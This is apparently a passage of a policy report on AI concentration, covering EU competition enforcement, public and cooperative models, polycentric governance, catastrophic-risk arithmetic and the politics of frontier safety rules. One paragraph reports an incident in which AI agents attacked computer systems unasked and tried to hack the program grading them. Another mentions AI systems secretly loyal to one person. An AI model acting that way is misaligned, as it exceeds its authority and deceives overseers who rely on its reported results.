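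| Duty | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connect other messaging apps | Meta | Two small apps, one with group chats |
| Give other firms access to phone features | Apple | 102 requests in under eight months of 2025; solutions for 22 requests |
| Same | Alphabet | 57 requests by March 2026; no solutions |
| Same, for Windows | Microsoft | Seven solutions |
| Allow other app stores on iPhones | Apple | At least five stores |
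| Open Android to other AI assistants | Alphabet | Due July 2027 |
| Share search data | Alphabet | Due January 2027 |

Some of the requests may have been unreasonable, and some of Apple's solutions are useful, such as letting other firms' alarm clock apps work while the phone sleeps. The Commission concludes that the law has made digital markets fairer. It cites more than 40 companies that have built on new ways to transfer users' data, and browsers that reported many more users after phones began to offer people a choice of browser. However, the Commission proposed and enforces this law, and its staff say it is "too soon to draw conclusions" about the messaging duty.

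The contrast between browsers and messaging suggests that such laws work best when people can switch without needing others to cooperate. A person can switch browsers with one tap and still visit the same websites. To switch messaging apps and still reach their friends, they need a small company to build the connection, Meta to approve it and the friends to opt in. Changing AI models is more like changing browsers, if users can take their history with them.

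The Commission decided that it was too early to require social networks to connect with one another, a requirement that would have helped Mastodon. A study it had ordered found that connecting social networks was technically harder than connecting messaging apps and that few users or businesses wanted it.

The Commission has moved faster on AI. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into Meta's decision to exclude competing AI assistants from WhatsApp, and six months later it ordered Meta to restore their access within five days. Meta said it would appeal (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The Commission relied on ordinary competition law, which allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Six months is quick for a competition case, but AI developers update their models more often than that.

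In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to let people summon other companies' assistants by voice and use them to act inside apps. Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants* reports that Google has a year to make the changes. Google objects that this level of access bypasses safeguards built into the phone and invites a security disaster, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). Google has a commercial interest in objecting, but the risk is real, because an assistant that can operate a banking app could also empty the user's account.

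Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is one of the seven gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act, so opening Android could help OpenAI, already among the largest AI developers, more than it helps a small company. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that many respondents wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully, but that the Commission will focus on enforcing the existing rules. The Commission is still considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the law already covers. Since November 2025 it has also been investigating whether to designate the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft.

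Cloud computing may be the better target for regulation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, proposes applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to parts of the AI industry. This law has often required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on similar terms. Under such a rule, a company such as SpaceX could not stop renting computers to Anthropic just because Anthropic competes with it, and a university would pay the same price for an hour of computing as a large developer. The rule would not increase the supply of chips, so a regulator would have to decide which customers wait during a shortage.

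### Public models and computers

A government can also pay for AI itself. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, define public AI as systems with transparent governance, accountability to the public, open access to the main components and a clear public purpose. They want governments to ensure that at least one fully open model always exists with abilities close to those of the best private ones. They also rank projects on six levels:

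| Level | Example | What private companies still control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies share components | PyTorch, Meta's kit for building models | Most of the technology |
| 2. A private platform serves a public purpose | Hugging Face's website | The platform |
| 3. Public computers | The EU's AI Factories | Chips, and many of the models that users train |
| 4. Public data and tools | Mozilla's Common Voice recordings | Chips and most models |
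| 5. Open models trained on commercial computers | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI | Computers |
| 6. Public data, models and computers | Spain's Alia | Chips |

Projects at the highest level, which Sieker and colleagues call "fully autonomous", are independent of AI developers and cloud companies, but they can still depend on chip makers. Spain, for example, trained Alia on a public supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips.

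Switzerland's Apertus is a similar project. The federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Along with the weights, they published the code and the methods for rebuilding the training data, which most open releases leave out. They also filtered the training data to remove material from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. The telecoms company Swisscom offers the model to Swiss businesses.

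The developers trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the larger version needed:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 13 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, the largest of the decentralised runs described earlier, and about 1/150 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It took roughly 6 million hours of chip time, which would cost $18 million at $3 an hour. A small country can easily afford that. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about that much on compute every four hours.

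In February 2025 the European Commission announced a larger programme, a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund is roughly half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so even this would probably not be enough to keep a public model at the frontier for more than one generation.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, doubt that more money will help much. They argue that even successful European AI companies pass much of the value they create to American developers and cloud providers, and that subsidies do not change the incentives behind this. Their examples include Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and the German translation company DeepL's partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Taxpayers would pay for part of Google's next product, for example, if a start-up trained its model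 on a publicly funded computer and then sold itself to Google.

Governments could reduce this problem by attaching conditions to their funding. Sieker and colleagues recommend guaranteeing computer time to projects that publish everything. Everyone, including Google, could then use the results.

The value of a public model also depends on how the market develops. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures, based on whether models become interchangeable and whether entering the market stays expensive. If models are interchangeable and cheap to make, many private companies will supply them and a public model adds little. If they are interchangeable but expensive to make (Gahntz's "Brent Crude AI" scenario), a few giant companies supply everyone, and a public model could limit their prices. If each generation needs more compute and private data than the last, a public model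 falls further behind unless its budget keeps growing.

Public ownership also gives power to the government that funds the model. A ministry could slant a national model's answers about an election, or withdraw funding from a laboratory that refused to slant them. Publishing the weights and training data makes slanting easier to detect and lets critics keep a copy of an earlier version, but it does not stop a government from secretly building another model on the same computers.

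### Sharing costs and data

Several organisations could share the cost of a model that none could afford alone. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, is a group of companies, universities and research bodies. It is trying to organise this kind of cost-sharing through Project Tapestry, in which organisations in different countries would develop an open model together. Members of such a project could use the low-communication training methods described earlier to train the model without moving their data.

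Twenty members paying $50 million each would have $1 billion, about what Goldstein and Salib think GPT-5 may have cost to train. But a member gains very little from its own payment. If one of the twenty leaves, the budget falls by 5%. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the model's error rises by a factor of:

0.95^(−0.05) ≈ 1.003

A member that left would save $50 million and could still download a model only about 0.3% worse, so every member has an incentive to leave. A consortium could give paying members early access to the model or a say in which languages and subjects it covers, but each of these benefits would make the project a little less open.

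Data cooperatives give people something besides money to bargain with. Members pool their data and decide together who may use it and on what terms. MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative founded in 2015, lets its members choose which research projects can use their records. The café owners in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model could pool their sales records in a similar way, and a chain that wanted to learn from those records would have to negotiate with the owners as a group.

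A cooperative's bargaining power depends on how easily a buyer can do without it. If ten hospitals hold equally useful scans, a developer can ignore any one of them, but a cooperative of all ten could ask for payment or a copy of the finished model. Ordinary conversations and web pages give people less to bargain with, because developers now rely more on practice problems that engineers create. Sellers also lose bargaining power over time, because a developer that has trained on last year's scans will pay only for what new ones add. Cooperatives are therefore likely to do best where knowledge is rare and changes quickly.

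### Many overseers instead of one

Polycentric governance means rule-making by several independent bodies with overlapping authority, none of which commands all the others. Alex Chalmers argues for applying it to AI in *When Decentralization Fails*, published by the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI. He wants the large laboratories to answer to many institutions at once rather than be broken up.

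Chalmers takes part of the argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the 1830s and admired its many churches, clubs and trade associations. Each had authority over only part of a person's life, and people belonged to several, so a person treated badly by one could turn to another. Tocqueville also saw that a self-governing town can be oppressive if everyone in it demands conformity. Chalmers concludes that freedom depends on having several authorities to appeal to, which moving power to a smaller community does not guarantee.

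The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without state control or private ownership. Many such arrangements failed. In those that lasted, users set the rules and noticed violations in the course of their own work, and several enforcement systems overlapped, so one could fail without disaster. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations share out the water within each canal, and a tribunal that has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for centuries settles disputes between them.

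Chalmers argues that cancer specialists learn what an AI tool does well by using it, and that a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. This resembles Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Without a new law, a licensing body could refuse to certify a practice that uses a tool its members consider unsafe, a public hospital could refuse to buy the tool, and an insurer could charge doctors more for using it.

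The insurer's influence comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose that an unapproved tool raises a doctor's yearly chance of facing a $1 million claim from 1% to 1.5%. The expected cost rises by:

(0.015 − 0.010) × $1,000,000 = $5,000

A hospital with 400 doctors would pay about $2 million more a year, which gives it a strong reason to demand a safer tool. But the insurer needs past claims to set the price, and a new model may be obsolete before enough accumulate.

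Having several overseers helps only if they judge independently. If a licensing body, an insurer and a public buyer each have an even chance of noticing a fault, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.5³ = 12.5%

If all three overseers rely on the same safety test from the developer, the chance that they all miss it is 50%, the same as with one.

Chalmers accepts that these institutions cannot undo the concentration of frontier development. He also leaves some problems, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, to governments acting alone or together. His checks apply when a developer wants to sell to a hospital, school or court, but not when it uses a model to speed up its own research. A powerful public buyer can also make matters worse, since an army may want fewer restrictions on a model than its developer does.

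*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, states and businesses, without claiming that they are persons. It proposes federal checks and balances among all four. The proposal is limited to liberal democracies with market economies because it needs institutions that can already divide power. For example, a licensing board can restrain a large company only if courts uphold its decisions.

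### Community-run AI and professional self-interest

Chalmers contrasts these institutions with proposals to hand AI to the communities it affects. He associates the idea with the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, and traces it to anarchist thinkers such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Murray Bookchin. In the fullest version of the idea, communities would own the computers and data and build small models for particular tasks.

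Chalmers asks who would belong to such a community and who would decide. A model that screens job applicants affects people in every town, and those who attend public meetings about it are often activists and professionals rather than a representative sample of the public. Somebody would also have to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes. Marx similarly objected to Proudhon that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if it has to be centralised. Chalmers also warns that small models would miss benefits that may need large ones, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

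These objections are serious for proposals to replace the large developers, but weaker for proposals to build alternatives alongside them. East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on their phones need only a small model, and Apertus shows that public institutions can pay for a medium-sized one. Community groups can also supply knowledge that specialists lack. The Distributed AI Research Institute paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own working conditions, which a licensing body of doctors would have no reason to study.

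An organised minority can also take control of professional bodies. A reader commenting on the essay points out that Ostrom's farmers wanted to keep using the water, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to save their jobs.

Professional bodies can use their authority to protect their members from competition. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, which many dentists sold at higher prices. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not exempt from competition law, because the state did not actively supervise it. A doctors' association might likewise reject an AI tool that would let nurses treat more patients, and call this a safety decision.

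The North Carolina case also partly supports Chalmers, since a federal agency and the courts corrected the board. Governments could make such abuses less likely by including patients on licensing boards and requiring the boards to publish their evidence. Governments would still have to judge hard cases, because the people who know most about a job often have the most to lose from its automation.

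### Cooperation across difference

Glen Weyl, an economist, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, favour giving more weight to a proposal when people who usually disagree both support it, so that no one group dominates a shared decision. *Why I Am a Pluralist* (Weyl, 2022) calls this "cooperation across diversity" and argues that such agreement deserves more trust than the same level of support from like-minded people.

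Take two equally large groups, such as doctors and patients, and two proposed rules for a medical AI. All the doctors and 20% of the patients support the first rule, while 60% of each group support the second. Both have 60% support overall. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates is one simple way to reward broad agreement:

| Rule | Doctors | Patients | Total support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
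| First | 100% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The second rule wins, and doctors cannot impose their preference just by taking part in large numbers. Taiwan's government used an online tool called Polis to look for such agreement when it drew up rules for Uber in 2015. The social network X shows users' corrections to a post when people who have often disagreed in the past rate the corrections as helpful.

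In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It then trained a model on principles that had support across groups with different opinions. This showed that public preferences could shape a model's training. But Anthropic chose the method and decided what to do with the result, and the public could not overrule the company.

Whoever defines the groups also has considerable power, because dividing people by profession, region or religion can produce different winners. Weyl wants the recognised groups to change as society does and the rules to be neutral between them. Requiring broad agreement can also produce deadlock. Because the groups' levels of support are multiplied together, a proposal with no support from one group scores zero, so a small industry group, if officially recognised, could block any new rule for AI developers.

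### How many alternatives already work

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, surveys projects of all these kinds. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study them and on nearly 30 systems, institutions and standards. It concludes that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. It also finds that those alternatives do not need to match frontier systems.

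Calling a system "working" could mean only that it runs, or also that it has many users, is independent of large companies, or can restrain them. Balsio works in the weakest sense, because its users can exchange messages with people on WhatsApp, but it has not noticeably reduced Meta's power. A list of live systems leaves out the projects that failed, so it cannot show how likely a new one is to succeed.

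Vance-Law and Bligen's organisation promotes decentralisation and has previously published several pieces on blockchain policy, including one written with the Ethereum company Flashbots. The Ethereum Foundation and two other builders wrote the survey's case studies about their own work. Tony Douglas, a co-founder of the center, praised decentralised AI in a press release from DCG, a cryptocurrency investment company. These ties don't make the survey wrong, and it openly identifies the two layers where its authors found no working alternative.

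Those two exceptions affect most of the other layers, because anyone who runs an open-weight model still depends on a large developer for the next model and on a chip maker for new machines. The finding that alternatives don't need to match the frontier holds for a hospital's routine work, but not for contests against opponents with newer models.

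## Whether spreading capability makes catastrophe more likely

Many of the proposals described so far would give more people access to capable AI. That helps if the main danger is a few people having too much power, but it may do harm if the main danger is somebody using AI to make a biological weapon or shut down a country's power grid, because that risk grows with the number of people who could do it.

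### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck, more than wisdom, explains why nobody has drawn one yet.

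Nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so only nine states have them. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could close every physics department, but someone would leak the secret or rediscover it. A few people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

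Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

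He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the answer could lie anywhere within a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, the reduction is between:

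log₁₀(2)/6 ≈ 5% and log₁₀(2)/3 ≈ 10%

The same reasoning applies to the number of people who have access to a dangerous capability. Going from five holders to ten makes little difference, but going from ten to ten million is a millionfold increase. The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing the weights of a dangerous model than against having ten frontier developers instead of five.

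Bostrom's general remedy is far more effective policing within countries and stronger global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Whoever ran such a system would have the kind of power that supporters of decentralisation want to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges serious drawbacks but barely discusses them in the paper. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

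Bostrom also describes catastrophes that need only two actors. If either superpower in the Cold War could have destroyed all of the other's missiles in a surprise attack, each would have had a strong reason to strike first. Keeping nuclear weapons away from everyone else would not have removed that danger.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that each of N actors has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what one does has no bearing on what the others do. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

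1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 in 10,000, the risk grows quickly:

| Actors | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Both assumptions are doubtful. The actors' chances are unlikely to be independent, because they all live in the same world and use much the same technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain attack is feasible, and that if it is, each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying it out each year. Each actor's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000. But the risk from 10,000 actors is now about 10% a year instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that every attempt would fail. That is still about a hundred times the risk from ten actors.

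Dependence on a single model can also make an accident worse. If 10,000 organisations run the same model, one hidden flaw could cause all of them to fail on the same day. Models from different developers are less likely to fail together, which is an argument for decentralisation.

Most people who download a model don't want to hurt anyone, and most of the rest lack the means. If an attack also requires a laboratory, rare skills and a year of work, perhaps 100 of the 10,000 could attempt it, and the yearly risk falls to 1%. However, AI might supply some of the missing skills, so the number of dangerous actors could rise even if no more people obtained a model.

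A powerful actor may also be more dangerous than a weak one. A president with an obedient robot army, for example, could use it to stay in office. If ten governments and companies each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, about the same as for a thousand actors at 1 in 10,000 each.

### Racing, and models that nobody can withdraw

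Even developers who mean no harm may take less care when they have more competitors. Suppose two more months of testing would cost a company $500 million in lost sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage. The testing is worth $2 billion to society. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, testing is worth only $200 million to it, and it does better by releasing the model immediately. Another competitor makes waiting more expensive because customers have another company to buy from.

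In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. He hopes to counter it with a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then usually became more interested in the practice. This can work for practices that job applicants and customers can see, but it is less likely to work for a flaw in training that only the developer knows about.

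Having only a few developers does not prevent accidents. Amodei cites a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm behaving the same way could take over the entire internet. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

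Nobody can correct or switch off a published model once thousands of people have copied its weights. If researchers discover in June that a model published in April can help to make a dangerous virus, every copy will keep that ability, and running it will become cheaper each year. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cybersecurity. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled attacker could still teach the model the missing material.

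Closed weights can escape too. If a thief copies a company's model, the company can no more recall that copy than a published one.

In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin suggested letting large AI chips run only if they receive fresh approval from three international bodies every week. In an emergency, withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, while people prepared for a dangerous new capability. Each approval would cover all such chips, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's. Small computers would be exempt, so some open models would continue to work. The plan is feasible only because so few companies make the chips, so even the best-known advocate of decentralised defence would rely on a concentrated industry as a last resort.

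### Defensive technology that is open to everyone

Buterin's main answer is to make attacks less likely to succeed. He introduced d/acc in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a way to speed up technology that protects people and anyone can use. The d stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy. Bostrom had earlier proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Buterin adds that the protection should not require a central authority to watch everybody.

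He divides defensive technology into four kinds:

| Kind | Protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large scale | War, disasters and failed infrastructure | Local power and food supplies, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, testing of waste water, faster vaccines |
| Cyber | Break-ins and fraud | Secure chips, software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification |
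| Information | Deception and manipulation | Corrections that users with opposing views rate as helpful, markets that reward accurate predictions |

Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence because people usually agree on who is attacking a bank's computers but often disagree about what counts as misinformation. Some cyber defence tools also protect privacy. For example, a person can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth.

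Good defences can offset a large increase in the number of potential attackers. If they reduce each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the yearly risk from 10,000 actors falls from 63% to 1%, the same as the risk from 100 actors without the defences.

Disease control can have a similar effect. If each infected person passes a virus to three others, the outbreak grows. If cleaner indoor air prevents 70% of infections, each person infects:

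3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.9 others

If air filters cut transmission enough, an outbreak shrinks regardless of who released the virus or why. This defence doesn't require anyone to identify terrorists or decide who may use AI.

But people tend to underinvest in this kind of protection. A café owner who buys an air filter also protects everyone her customers would have infected, but those people don't pay her for it. Governments may therefore have to subsidise or require such equipment. Defensive tools can also help attackers, since a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. As Bostrom points out, for some technologies the attacker may have the advantage however long defenders have to prepare.

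### What cyberattacks show, and what they leave open for biology

Attackers first used widely available AI on a large scale in 2026. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

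These findings support both sides to some extent. Cheap models did help attackers, as the objection predicts. But ordinary defences still worked where people used them, and if open models had not been published, the attackers would still have had resold access to closed ones. However, a small clinic may have nobody to install updates or check its backups, and AI lets attackers try many more of these neglected systems at little extra cost.

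AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but someone then has to fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports may have been recent, and the ledger may miss some repairs. Even so, maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a correction and check that it breaks nothing else.

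This evidence from software is a poor guide to biological risk. A software company can send a correction to a million computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and distribute. Most organisations can restore stolen or damaged data from a backup, but deaths are permanent. Cyberattacks also happen every day, so defenders learn quickly which precautions work. A biological catastrophe could be the first attack of its kind, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

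Unlike most hackers, biological attackers need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and each gives somebody a chance to stop them. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Restricting those machines would reduce the danger more than restricting language models that can already explain the published science. But a model that could guide a beginner through the laboratory work would still add to the risk.

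### One project or several

Some people would go further than restricting open models and merge the leading developers into a single project, probably under the American government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One reason for merging is that each additional developer makes it more likely that someone will build a system that escapes human control.

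A single project would end the race among Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think this would help less than it seems. Regulation could also slow that race, teams within one project might still compete, and rival companies have reasons to expose each other's failures.

The effect of centralising Western AI development on a race with China is unclear. Combining the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which would let it slow down later for safety work. But China might respond by combining its own developers, and a large government project might be slower and less inventive. An American government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

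The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, and the government could help protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and might start sooner.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor whose experts could detect wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, merging two centres of power. Davidson and Hadshar worry in particular about secret loyalties, where somebody trains an AI system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Rival developers would have the skill and motive to look for these. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without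 anyone having planned it.

The project's founders could write rules to limit its power, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than real competitors. A monopoly can change its own rules once it is powerful enough, but when companies compete, customers can leave one that stops serving them.

They tentatively conclude that merging the developers would probably do more harm than good, but they call the question very uncertain and name several assumptions that could reverse their answer. One is that the chance of disaster from AI that escapes control is below 10%. Someone who thinks that disaster is much more likely, and expects a single project to be substantially safer, could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange.

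A single project would also do little about the dangers in Bostrom's example. Thousands of people would still have copies of already published models, and Chinese companies could keep publishing new ones. Merging five developers into one cuts the number of actors by less than a factor of ten.

### Wide access with safeguards

A capability can be widely available without everyone holding the model's weights. A company can let anyone use its model while it refuses dangerous requests, watches for suspicious patterns and closes attackers' accounts. It can also vet the staff of a vaccine laboratory and then let them use functions that it denies to the public. Many people then get the benefits and the company can still withdraw the model, but every user depends on the company's judgement, including those it wrongly shuts out.

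Hadshar and Davidson describe several arrangements that would limit this dependence. In one, a single project would do only the expensive early training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In another, several independent developers would each need approval from a central body before training a much more capable model.

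They also suggest making the leading developer sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Anton Korinek estimated, those rivals would be at most about a year behind. The buyers would be other developers with their own security staff, so this would spread power without giving the weights to everybody. It would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

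Another compromise is to give defenders early access. A developer might let banks, hospitals and software maintainers use a new model to find and repair flaws for several months before the public can use a similar one. Suppose that they have four months and that half of the remaining vulnerable computers install a correction each month. If the correction is ready at once, the share still exposed at the end is:

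0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If the maintainers need three of the four months to write the fix, half the computers are still exposed. The backlog in Anthropic's ledger suggests that paying for more maintainers could be as useful as giving them a longer head start. Any head start can last only about as long as the lag of open models, which is currently a few months.

Early access also gives its recipients an advantage over competitors. If only the largest banks and software companies receive it, their smaller competitors will be easier to attack, and customers will have another reason to leave them. A programme could reduce this effect by reserving places for small hospitals and volunteer projects, and by sharing every fix with everyone.

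### Whether safety rules entrench large firms

Large companies can often afford safety rules that would ruin a small one. This became a central dispute in American AI policy in the autumn of 2026, after Amodei called for slower progress. His September plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees.
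- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and audits, and limit how far AI could improve itself without human control. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios.

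David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic had already faced this accusation for supporting regulation.

Critics who favour stronger regulation also distrust Anthropic's role. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. His companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), argues that Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors fails because bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties. Timothy Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

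Some safety advocates objected for a different reason when a draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October. They said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Who would bear the cost of a rule is a better guide to its effects than a company's motives. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, they would add about 0.05% to Anthropic's compute bill at its 2026 rate of spending, but they would take up 40% of a start-up's $50 million budget.

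Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, offers some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after enforcement began in 2018. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

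An agreement among companies to slow down could also protect them from competition. Competition law normally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce, because doing so could keep prices high. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support. A regulator that set the limits after hearing from small developers and customers would leave less room for abuse than a private agreement among the leading companies.

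Exempting small developers is the obvious answer to the problem of cost. The leaked bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Sacks replied that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The models discussed earlier show where the line would fall:

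| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, trained over the internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Marin's 2026 model, as planned | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Apertus, from Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | 9,400% |

The threshold would exempt the decentralised and public projects for now. But at Apertus's cost per operation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $29 million, and that figure will fall as chips improve. Sacks is therefore right that a fixed threshold would eventually cover companies far from the frontier. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly or add a test of company size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI includes a size test, reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

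A higher threshold creates a safety problem, however. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take less than 10^25 in about two years. A small company could then train an equally dangerous model without any of the duties that applied to the first one. Limits on the pace of frontier development can sensibly exempt everyone behind the leaders, but protections against biological weapons have to cover any model with dangerous abilities, regardless of who made it or how it ranks.

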